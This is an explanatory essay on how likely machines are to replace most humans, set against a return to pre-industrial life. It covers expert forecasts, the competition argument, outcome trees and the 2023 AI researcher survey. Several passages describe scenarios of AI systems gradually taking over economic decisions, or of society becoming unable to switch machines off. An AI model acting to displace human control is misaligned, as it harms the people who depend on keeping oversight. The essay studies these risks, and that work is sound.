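# How likely machines are to replace most humans, and what a return to pre-industrial conditions would take

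## What replacement and pre-industrial conditions mean

The replacement of humans by machines involves how much of people's current work machines will take over, how soon, and what would happen to the people. Machines have taken over particular kinds of work since the Industrial Revolution, the shift to coal, steam and factories that began in eighteenth-century Britain. More recently, economists, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and professional forecasters have estimated the probability that computers and robots will take over most kinds of work, or nearly everything humans do. Many commentators expect this to happen if technology continues to develop. They believe it could be prevented only by a catastrophe or revolt that ended industrial society and returned people to the conditions of three centuries ago.

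People use "replacement" for anything from a program reading X-rays in a hospital to a planet with no humans left, and "pre-industrial" for anything from a long blackout to the Stone Age. Nobody can compare the probabilities of the two without first specifying which events the words refer to.

### Grades of replacement

In the mildest grade of replacement, a machine does one task that a worker used to do, such as adding up a column of figures, and the worker keeps the rest of the job. A more severe grade is feasible automation of everything, in which machines could do all human work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Surveys of AI researchers use the terms "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labour" for this grade, and the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) includes the instruction "Think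 feasibility, not adoption".

Replacement in work means that employers actually use machines in place of most human workers. This would show up in employment records, but automation can be feasible without showing up there.

Replacement in control means that machines, instead of people, steer the economy, the state and other institutions. People could lose control without becoming poor. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans might lose influence in small steps, describes a future in which they keep their purchasing power through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income, while labour's share of national income falls towards zero and AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In this scenario, which is not evidence that it will happen, output would grow and the usual statistics would look healthy. People could also stop working but keep control. For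 example, citizens who live on dividends from automated factories might still elect a government that can shut the factories down.

The most extreme grade is replacement of the human population itself. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of extinction. Humans could turn into something different enough that it no longer counts as *Homo sapiens*, or they could die out and leave no continuation. Some people would hesitate to call the first replacement. Survey questions do not always separate even the broader grades. AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which combines loss of population and loss of control in one number that nobody can split afterwards.

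These grades are listed in order of severity, but they could happen in a different order. For example, a machine could design a plague that kills everyone at a time when most adults still have jobs.

The Victoria line of the London Underground shows how far apart neighbouring grades can be. When it opened in 1968, it was the first metro in the world with automatic train operation, according to the trade magazine Rail Engineer. The train drives itself, and *1967 tube stock*, a reference page on the line's original trains, lists the driver's remaining tasks as watching the platform in mirrors or on screens, closing the doors, pressing two Start buttons and supervising the run. After more than forty years of service, engineers replaced the whole control system with a newer automatic one, but the driver stayed. A newspaper passage reproduced by RailScot (2020) describes the driver as sitting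 up front "for reassurance".

A second employee, the guard, used to close the doors, but the Victoria line's trains ran without guards from the start. So a machine took over the driver's main skill, but it was the guard's job that disappeared. Metros in some other cities, such as Copenhagen, have no drivers, which suggests that machines could do the remaining duties too, though refitting an old line costs money and the definition of feasible automation includes a condition about cost. A correct prediction in 1967 that a machine would soon drive an Underground train would have given almost no indication of whether the line would still employ drivers in 2020.

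The probability that machines replace humans at work depends on whether automation is feasible and on whether employers adopt it if it is. Bostrom makes the general point that having a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. Loss of human control is a further step, with its own probability given that jobs are lost. As an invented example, if feasible automation has a 90% chance, adoption a 50% chance given feasibility, and loss of control a 20% chance given adoption, the chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9%. Two people could therefore put the chance of "replacement" at 90% and 9% without disagreeing, because one means feasible automation and the other means all three events.

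### The marks of pre-industrial life

Pre-industrial conditions are life without powered industry, in which muscle, wood, wind and water supply the energy and most people produce food. The historian Tony Wrigley called this world "the organic economy", a term that Campop (2024), the Cambridge group for population history, also uses. Nearly all the energy came from plants, as food for people, fodder for animals or wood for fires, and plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them. The energy supply was therefore limited by land, and more land for sheep meant less for grain. According to an article on VoxEU, Britain would have had to cover its entire surface with woodland to smelt iron with charcoal in the quantities it produced in the mid-nineteenth century.

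According to Wrigley's figures, published by VoxEU, England and Wales used about 65,000 terajoules of energy a year in the 1560s. For some three million inhabitants, that comes to roughly 21 gigajoules per person, or a little under 700 watts of continuous power. Human and animal muscle supplied more than half, firewood a third, coal about a tenth, and wind and water together about 1%. By the 1850s consumption had reached roughly 110 gigajoules per person, and more than nine-tenths of it came from coal.

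Another mark of pre-industrial conditions is that a large share of people farm. The economic historian Robert Allen (2000), in *Economic structure and agricultural productivity in Europe, 1300-1800*, estimates that about three-quarters of the population of England, France, Germany and Poland lived from agriculture in 1500. These shares are a reasoned guess. Allen had no occupational censuses for that date, so he subtracted the townspeople and assumed, with some support from later Dutch records, that 80% of the rest farmed. Campop (2024) puts agriculture's share of the labour force in England and Wales at about 64% in the 1590s and only 11% by 1911. The world figure was 26.1%, or 916 million people, in 2023, according to FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. Even with so many people farming, the pre-industrial food supply was not secure. According to Campop, the famine of 1597–8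 killed one to two per cent of the English and Welsh population, and the bad harvests of the 1690s killed around a tenth of the people in Scotland and in France.

The economic historians Bolt and van Zanden estimate that average world income per person rose from $1,174 in 1820 to $14,700 in 2016, both in 2011 dollars. They rate their 1820 data as moderate or low in quality for every region, and their data for sub-Saharan Africa before 1950 as highly speculative. An error of a third would still leave a gap of about eightfold or more. Income grew much more slowly before 1820, rising by only about half from the year 1000, according to Angus Maddison's estimates in the OECD's *The World Economy*.

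The last mark is the number of people alive. According to Our World in Data, a research site, about one billion people were alive in 1800, and growth had averaged 0.04% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1700. At that rate, a population takes about 1,700 years to double. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. A world without industry might support more than one billion, since farmers now have better crops and know more than their ancestors did. Still, a quick return to organic energy would almost certainly kill an enormous number of people, and a gradual one would mean that the population shrank for generations.

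No single measure is enough to identify pre-industrial life, but the energy source is the best one because so much else depends on it. England already got half its energy from coal around 1700, while Italy in the 1860s still used energy much as Tudor England had. Allen estimates that only 36% of England's people were in farming by 1800. Income can also mislead. Britain's income per person in 1820 was $3,306, close to the $3,491 of sub-Saharan Africa in 2016, a region with power stations, mobile phones and vaccines.

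By these measures, a recession falls far short of a return to pre-industrial conditions. In Bolt and van Zanden's figures, Eastern Europe's income per head fell by 13% between 1990 and 2000 but was still more than seven times the world average of 1820. By 2010 it had almost doubled. World income per head would have to fall by 92% from its 2016 level to reach that of 1820.

A plateau is a future in which industrial society continues and machines never replace most humans. People still have electricity, tractors and jobs. They also keep these in a deliberate halt, in which governments stop or ban some technology, such as advanced AI, but keep the rest of industry. Bostrom points out that a halt would have to be global and permanent to settle the long-run future. That would be politically demanding, but it wouldn't require a return to pre-industrial life. Extinction would leave nobody to live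 in any conditions. Of these outcomes, only a loss of industry, meaning a lasting failure of electricity and the production that depends on it, could bring back pre-industrial life. Those conditions would last only after an unrecovered collapse, in which industry never returns. Survivors might rebuild, and Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humans survive but never recover from.

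### What a probability means for an event that happens at most once

The probability that machines will replace most humans is a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence, because nobody can rerun history and count how often machines replace people. Someone with a 20% credence in an event regards 20 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays one pound if the event happens. Bostrom uses probability in this sense when he argues that the future is partly predictable. He counts it as partly predictable if there are grounds for giving different outcomes different probabilities, or for criticising one set of probabilities as less reasonable than another.

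The outcome cannot show whether 20% was the right number, because a 20% forecast allows for both results. But others can check a forecaster's record over many questions. Her forecasts are well calibrated if about one in five of the events she gives a 20% chance happen, about seven in ten of those she gives 70%, and so on. Calibration alone is not much of an achievement. Someone who knows that it rains on one day in three can forecast a 33% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

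Track records are an even weaker check on forecasts about the replacement of humans. Forecasters build their records mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and it is unclear how far skill at those carries over to a question about the next century. Small probabilities also take many questions to test. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events. The chance that none of them happens is 37% if she is right, and 13% if the true probability of each is 2%. A hundred resolved questions are therefore barely enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

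Readers can at least check right away whether a set of probabilities is consistent. If the outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every case, their probabilities must add up to 100%.

### The outcome tree

An outcome tree applies that rule by dividing the future one question at a time. If replacement means machines doing what most human workers now do, the first question is whether industry collapses before that happens. If it doesn't, the second is whether governments halt the technology for good. If they don't, the third is whether machines replace most workers or industrial society continues without that ever happening.

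The following numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose collapse has a 5% chance, a deliberate halt has a 10% chance if there is no collapse, and replacement has a 50% chance if there is neither collapse nor a halt.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 5% | 5% |
| Deliberate halt | 95% × 10% | 9.5% |
| Replacement in work | 95% × 90% × 50% | 42.75% |
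| Plateau | 95% × 90% × 50% | 42.75% |

Suppose also that survivors rebuild industry after nine in ten collapses, which is another invented figure. The chance of lasting pre-industrial life is then a tenth of the 5% chance of collapse, or 0.5%. In the other 4.5% of cases, industry returns and the same outcomes are possible again. If the odds stay the same in every round, the total chance is about 44.8% for replacement and 0.52% for unrecovered collapse, so including the repeated rounds makes little difference.

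In the simple version without the loop, the outcomes other than replacement add up to 57.25%. Lasting pre-industrial life accounts for less than a hundredth of that total, so a 57% chance that machines will not replace most workers is very different from a 57% chance of returning to pre-industrial life. Much more pessimistic assumptions narrow the gap but don't close it. If collapse has a 30% chance and recovery follows in only half the cases, the chance of unrecovered collapse rises to 15%, and the chance of an outcome without replacement, before any rebuilding, rises to 68.5%. A serious version would also need a branch for extinction and separate trees for replacement in control and in population.

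The last fork matters most to the common view that nothing short of collapse or political upheaval could stop the machines. Anyone who holds this view needs an argument that replacement is certain, or very nearly certain, if neither collapse nor a halt happens. If it is certain, the invented 50% at that fork becomes 100%, the plateau drops out of the table, and the probability of replacement rises to 85.5%.

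## The argument that only collapse or revolt could stop replacement

For more than sixty years, computer scientists, roboticists and company founders have argued that machines will replace people if technology keeps developing. Most gave dates, some of which have passed. They meant different degrees of replacement, so a failed forecast about what could be automated is only weak evidence against a forecast about whether humans would stay in control.

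### Individual forecasts and how they fared

The most quoted early forecast comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the forecast to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in AGIRecord, an anonymous online tracker of AI forecasts, scores it as wrong by 1985, but it was already wrong by 1980, twenty years after he first wrote it.

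But Simon was forecasting what machines could feasibly automate, and he didn't expect people to run out of work. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the rest of the passage, which relies on comparative advantage. Suppose a machine is a hundred times as fast as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as fast at clearing rubble. As long as machines are scarce, their owners earn more by using them for bookkeeping, and people clear the rubble. Simon thought people would keep jobs on rough ground, such as driving earth-moving equipment, as well as some face-to-face services and some kinds of problem-solving.

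The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to design better machines would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine cleverer than any human to about 1994, give or take ten years. Both dates passed without such a machine. These misses probably make the field look more reckless than it was, because people remember the boldest forecasts. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines outsmarting people was a long way off, if it ever came. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility.

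In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec gave a timetable that is easier to check. He expected general-purpose robots with roughly the brainpower of a reptile to work in factories, warehouses and offices between 2000 and 2010, and some households to buy them eventually. Robots that learned from their mistakes would follow between 2010 and 2020, find jobs everywhere and perhaps become the largest industry on earth. Robots that rehearse tasks in simulation would come in the 2020s, and robots with general human competence in the 2030s. In a 1995 interview with *Wired* (recorded in Elon University's database of predictions), he said that by 2040 "there will be no job people can do better than robots".

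The year 2040 is still ahead, but the stages Moravec predicted by 2020 did not arrive on time. Households bought robot vacuums and factories bought many more robot arms, but nobody sold a machine that could do general housework. Ordinary processors reached the speeds in Moravec's timetable on time or early, but engineers have been slower than he expected to turn that speed into skill.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He used "singularity" for the point at which smarter machines take over progress and human forecasts stop working. People were still in charge when the thirty years ended in 2023. The forecast is hard to call a plain failure, though, because "the means"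 is vague and because Vinge also gave a wider window, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, was more worried about machines replacing the population. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought that growing computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that a robot species able to copy itself would be only a small step further. He cites two estimates of whether humans will survive. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a risk of almost half. Joy gives no deadline for either estimate, and neither is a probability that machines will replace people. He also expected circuits made of single molecules to be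 enormously lucrative before 2010, and a breakthrough towards machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule by about 2020, but neither happened.

In the most prominent recent forecast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). The first year has passed without any such rise. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, doesn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by mid-2027 either, though he notes that employers have slowed their hiring of young workers in the jobs most open to automation.

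Amodei has changed his emphasis since then. In May 2026 he suggested that when machines do 90% of a job, people expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology. Even what he originally warned of was far milder than replacement in work, because 20% unemployment would leave 80% of the labour force employed.

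The misses are a good reason to distrust the predicted dates but a weaker reason to reject the prediction itself, because a machine that did not arrive in 1978 or 1994 could still arrive in 2035.

### The premises

The argument behind these forecasts can do without a date. Reduced to its steps, it goes like this:

1. Machines that can do all human work are possible, and someone will invent them.
2. Whoever adopts them gains an advantage over whoever doesn't.
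3. Nobody can afford to hold back while others go ahead.
4. Therefore machines will replace people, unless technological society itself stops.

The fullest recent statement comes from Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of the startup Mechanize. *The future of AI is already written* (2025) compares civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, whose arrival at the bottom people can delay with barriers but not prevent. The three have a commercial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. Their launch announcement, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *You Better Mechanize*, describes a business developing virtual work environments and training data for "the full automation of the economy", and their essay ends with a job advertisement.

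Barnett and colleagues assume that a machine can in principle perform any task. Most of their evidence is meant to show that people soon invent whatever has become possible. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train the language model GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022.

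These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. But every invention on the list turned out to be possible, so they don't show whether a machine that does every job is possible. Vinge took this doubt more seriously. He mentioned a minority view that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe, which would mean the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. In that case, he wrote, there might never be a singularity. Progress since then has weakened the worry, particularly about replacement in work, since a machine can do a job without being conscious or resembling a brain.

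Barnett and colleagues support the claim about competition with the example of cleaning rooms. Someone with a vacuum cleaner works faster, but every room still needs a person in it. A robot that cleans by itself removes that limit, because its maker can build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. They conclude that machines that work without people will eventually outcompete tools that help workers. Moravec described the same process in his Wired interview as a series of voluntary purchases, in which a family buys a robot to clean the house, then upgrades to one that learns, then to one that talks like a person.

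This is plausible for cleaning, where customers mostly care whether the floor is clean. It is less clear for jobs in which the customer is partly paying for a person. Victoria line trains still have a driver at the front, more than half a century after machines became able to drive them. The example also assumes that the robot is cheap and reliable, and Moravec's timetable was wrong on that point.

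The argument depends mostly on its third step, that nobody can hold back. Vinge argued that a law against such machines would only guarantee that someone else got them first, and that progress would continue even if every government feared it. Amodei compared AI development to a train, telling Axios that nobody can stop it by stepping in front of it, though he thought people could steer it by ten degrees.

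Barnett and colleagues support the claim with history. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but failed to hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

They also address two apparent counterexamples: the United States nearly gave up on nuclear power, and the whole world has so far refrained from cloning humans. They answer that the United States lost little by restricting nuclear power, because coal, gas and dams do roughly the same job. They say the proper test is a technology without a substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. On cloning, they answer that it would take many decades to give any country an advantage, so one generation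 of restraint is weak evidence against their argument.

The reply about cloning is fair, but the nuclear weapons example supports their argument much less than they suggest. Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, but only nine states have them, and no one has used them in war since 1945. Weapons that a few governments own and keep in storage are a poor model for replacement at work, which would require employers to use the machines nearly everywhere, every day.

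There is also a gap between the third step and the conclusion. Suppose two countries would each rather build the machines whatever the other does, but both would prefer neither having them to both having them. Each will build if it has to decide alone. If they can inspect each other's data centres and punish cheating, each may do better not to build. So an agreement might work even if nobody can hold back alone. To rule that out, the argument also needs the claim that governments can't agree on a ban or can't enforce one.

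Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, challenges the historical evidence in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, and that the Incas loaded goods on llamas' backs when they could have harnessed the animals to carts. He concludes that societies can leave a useful technology unused. He adds that governments changed the course of energy technology by subsidising renewable power for years before it could compete with fossil fuels.

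I don't think either case seriously weakens the argument, because the Aztecs did without wheeled transport only until rivals arrived from across the ocean, and no large economy today is that isolated.

Renewable power succeeded by becoming more competitive, which fits the premise that competition decides outcomes. The equivalent for work would be AI tools that keep human workers competitive. Drago thinks such tools could do this for a long time, but does not claim they could do it forever.

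His charge that the position is unfalsifiable is harder to answer. If people give up a technology, defenders of the position can always reply that the technology never offered a decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues could meet the objection by naming the decisive technologies in advance, and they do name AI. But they set no deadline, so their prediction could not be proved wrong however long people kept their jobs.

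### Why gradual displacement looks like the default

People who accept the argument expect machines to displace people gradually unless someone intervenes. This displacement continues existing trends and needs no particular event. Employers buy a better program, customers choose the cheaper service, and the share of work that people do falls a little. Joy quotes a passage about the same drift in decision-making, written by Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society. In the passage, people let machines make more decisions because the results are better, until society is so complex and so dependent on the machines that switching them off would amount to suicide.

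Avoiding replacement would require something to break the trend. A catastrophe would have to be severe enough to stop power stations and factories across the world. A revolt like the one in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which a society has destroyed its machines, would require people to organise against industry and win.

Unlike collapse or revolt, displacement needs no single event, which explains why so many people expect it but doesn't by itself make it probable. Thousands of small steps have to keep going in the same direction for decades, and a trend can flatten without anything dramatic happening. A better reason to treat displacement as the default is that failed attempts are easy to retry. A company whose robot breaks too many plates can try next year's model, while people whose revolution fails may not get another chance for generations.

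In some forecasts, replacement is sudden. Vinge extrapolated a steady trend in computer hardware, but he expected it to lead to a change faster than any earlier technical revolution. He thought this change might surprise even the researchers who caused it.

### Bostrom's four futures and Vinge's three

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom sorts the possible long-run futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. On a plateau, it stays near its present level. In posthumanity, people or their successors acquire abilities far beyond those of any human today. Machine replacement has no family of its own. It would count as extinction if machines killed everyone, and as posthumanity if they worked for people who had greatly enhanced themselves. Treating replacement and collapse as the only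 options leaves out the possibility of a plateau.

Fourteen years after his original forecast, Vinge (2007) considered what could follow if the singularity never came, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He still called it the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. In his scenario, engineers keep getting faster computers but never learn to write software that exploits them. Huge projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them, and some automated systems fail dangerously. He noted that a human flight controller occasionally lets two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point. Buyers then lose interest in more advanced chips, manufacturers slow down, and hardware stagnates even without a physical limit. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams.

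So far the opposite has happened. Programs that learn from data have improved as their makers gave them more computing power, and companies have bought more advanced chips as a result. Vinge's precondition looks considerably less likely than it did in 2007, though dangerous failures of the kind he described could still discourage employers from removing people altogether.

He described three ways in which history might go on from there:

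- In A Return to MADness, countries under environmental stress go back to mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to annihilate the attacker. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary of the talk by its host, describes "one bad afternoon" of war that sends people back to the Stone Age, after which they dwindle to extinction.
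- In The Golden Age, the population declines peacefully to about three billion, education and communication spread, and everyone reaches a high standard of living. Progress continues slowly over thousands of years.
- In The Wheel of Time, disasters and recoveries of different sizes follow one another. The heroes are archaeologists and people who dig through old software for lost tools.

In his slides, Vinge calls The Wheel of Time much more plausible than The Golden Age. The Long Now Foundation reports that he thought it the most probable of the three scenarios. He gave no percentages, and he admitted that people know almost nothing about such cycles, except that the worst disaster could kill everyone.

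The three scenarios correspond fairly well to Bostrom's extinction, plateau and recurrent collapse. They also depend on machines never becoming superhuman, but machines don't have to be superhuman to replace most workers. A robot that cleans, drives and files papers about as well as an average person, at a lower price, could take most jobs. Machines could therefore replace many workers even in the Age of Failed Dreams.

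### The missing middle

The default argument, that only collapse could prevent replacement, is strongest over very long periods. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance each year that machines replace most workers if they haven't already, is a constant 1%. After a century, the chance that people still hold most jobs is 37%, and after five centuries it is below 1%. If the hazard rate never falls, any plateau in automation eventually ends in replacement unless collapse comes first. With invented rates of 2% a year for replacement and 0.2% for collapse, replacement comes first about 91% of the time.

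The argument then depends on the hazard rate staying up. If the rate is 2% a year for twenty years, 1% for the next twenty, and keeps halving every twenty years after that, the chance that replacement ever happens is only about 55%. In the other 45% of cases, industrial society continues indefinitely with people at work, if nothing else destroys it. The rate could fall like this if machines took over the easy tasks first and the remaining ones were much harder, or if customers and voters became more determined to keep people in the jobs that were left.

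A selective ban would lower the rate deliberately. Joy proposed "relinquishment", in which people would give up the most dangerous research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology but keep the rest of science and industry. His main precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the conventions of 1972 on biological weapons and 1993 on chemical weapons reinforced. He conceded that a ban on technologies with large commercial markets would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, and that companies and citizens would resist the loss of secrecy and privacy.

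Biological weapons are rather easy to ban, since a country that gives them up loses little money and may lose little military strength. Advanced AI could bring both wealth and military strength, so Barnett and colleagues would expect a ban on it to fail. They may be right, and a ban may also be hard to maintain for centuries. These are reasons to think a ban is unlikely to succeed, but a successful one would still leave the rest of industry running.

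### A forecast built from parts

The Uncertain Future, a web calculator from about 2009, allowed for this middle ground. Users entered their own estimates for separate questions, such as whether human-level AI is possible, how much computing power a simulated brain would need, and how likely a disaster was to set back or destroy civilisation. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the model ran until it reached human-level AI, a catastrophe or the year 2070. Runs that reached 2070 without either would have covered a successful ban on AI as well as every kind of technical failure to build it.

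The designers gave two reasons for building the forecast from parts. First, if someone's overall guess is very different from the calculated result, at least one of the two is mistaken, or one uses information missing from the other. Second, two people who disagree about the total can find which estimate they disagree on. For example, a believer in the default argument and a sceptic might discover that they agree about hardware and differ only about the risk of war.

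The model's main weakness is that it treated the user's uncertainties about each part as independent. The designers acknowledged this and gave an example. A working brain simulation will need both more computing power and better brain scanning if it has to copy individual neurons than if a coarse copy is enough.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that adequate hardware and adequate scanning each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2070. In the independent case, the arrival of one doesn't change the chance of the other. In the linked case, there is a 50% chance that a coarse copy is enough. If it is, each has a 90% chance of arriving by 2070, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance.

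| By 2070 | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Both arrive | 25% | 41% |
| Only one arrives | 50% | 18% |
| Neither arrives | 25% | 41% |

Each part has a 50% chance in both columns, but the link between the parts makes complete success and complete failure much more likely. The Uncertain Future similarly warns that if all technology moves faster or slower than the user expects, the model gives too little probability to very early AI and to long stagnation.

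Disaster is also linked to the other parts. Faster research could bring human-level AI sooner and make engineered diseases easier to produce, while a war could destroy the factories that make advanced chips. The calculator missed at least one such link, because it let human intelligence enhancement speed up AI research but not the risks. An outcome tree can avoid this problem if the person filling it in estimates the probability of each event given everything that has already happened on that branch.

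## What surveys and forecasting panels say about full automation

The Uncertain Future used one user's estimates at a time, while surveys average the answers of hundreds or thousands of specialists to similar questions. The best-known survey result is a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers who answered a nearly identical question in the same survey gave an average answer of 2116.

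### The survey behind both dates

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the survey in October 2023 and published it in a journal two years later as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The answers are more than three years old, so they are better read as a baseline than as current opinion. The team collected the names of researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and offered $50 for a questionnaire of about 15 minutes. In response, 2,778 researchers (15%) replied.

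There is little sign that the low response rate left the sample dominated by people with strong views about the future of AI. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level machines would arrive. But researchers in industry, who probably know the most about systems that companies haven't released, were underrepresented. They were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

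Some respondents answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others one about full automation of labour (FAOL). HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. FAOL means the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The dates given for HLMI and FAOL are not forecasts of when employers will replace workers.

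Half the respondents received three probabilities, such as 50%, and estimated the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached each one. The other half received three numbers of years and estimated the chance of HLMI within each. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three pairs of year and probability. They averaged the resulting curves across respondents for each year, and the published 50% date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

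A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw data and found some poor fits. One respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98% on the fitted curve. But using more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly hardly changed the average.

| Survey year | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
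|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The date by which surveyed researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered four more venues than the 2022 one, but researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the change reflects a shift in opinion rather than the wider sample. Opinion could easily have shifted again since.

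### Seventy years between two similar questions

If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every job, unless a job involves more than its tasks. A consistent respondent should therefore put FAOL no later than HLMI. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put it 69 years later, and the gap was even wider in the two earlier surveys. Different people answered the two questions, but Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random and had 1,714 usable answers to one and 774 to the other, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

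Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but one possible cause is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The people who answered the HLMI question had no such prompt, so they may have read "every task" and pictured only the tasks that came to mind.

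The other possible explanation is an instruction that only the HLMI group received, to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain part of the gap, since people who allow for disruption should give later dates, but probably not all of it. When Adamczewski repeated the original method, the average probability of FAOL reached 20% in 2051, by which time the average for HLMI had already passed 50%. If the instruction were the only difference, and any disruption ruled out full automation by that date, the researchers would have to believe there was at least a 60% chance of disruption by 2051, because 50% × 40% is 20%. For comparison, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress. Milder disruptions would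 count too, but it is hard to see them raising the chance to 60%.

Forecasts also depended on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities. Those who filled in years for HLMI reached a 50% chance after 17 years, or 2040, while those who filled in probabilities reached it after 34 years, or 2057. The effect also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski gives without any fitted curves. The median respondent answered 20 years when asked when the chance would be 50%, but 30% when asked for the chance within 20 years.

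So three ways of asking about what should be nearly the same event produced estimates of 2040, 2057 and 2116. Many of the researchers seem to have worked out an answer on the spot, because the wording would have made much less difference if they had been reporting settled estimates.

The date 2116 also matches almost nobody's opinion. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that individuals gave to FAOL by 2080 or 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. Suppose half of a group is sure machines will be able to do every job by 2060 and the other half is sure they never will. The average probability reaches 50% by 2060 and never rises further. Something like this happened in the survey, where the average probability of FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

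Adamczewski's solution is to pool the answers to both questions and take the median probability for each year instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. He says he has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. Pooling doesn't resolve which question people understood properly, but it does stop readers from picking the date they like, as many seem to have done. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

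### The condition about disruption

Respondents in the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This instruction matters more for the choice between replacement and collapse than for the gap. The same wording appears in the 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts (2022) has published as respondents saw it, and in the 2023 questionnaire.

The 2047 date therefore assumes that nothing goes badly wrong for science. In an outcome tree, it belongs on the branch where industry hasn't collapsed. If there is, say, a 10% chance that some disaster stops AI research before 2047, the overall chance falls only from 50% to 45%. But nobody can cite the survey as evidence that collapse is unlikely, since the researchers had to exclude collapse from their answers.

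It is less clear how respondents treated a deliberate halt. A worldwide ban on AI research would disrupt scientific activity, but people who favoured the ban wouldn't call the disruption negative. Some respondents may therefore have excluded this possibility, while others may have included it.

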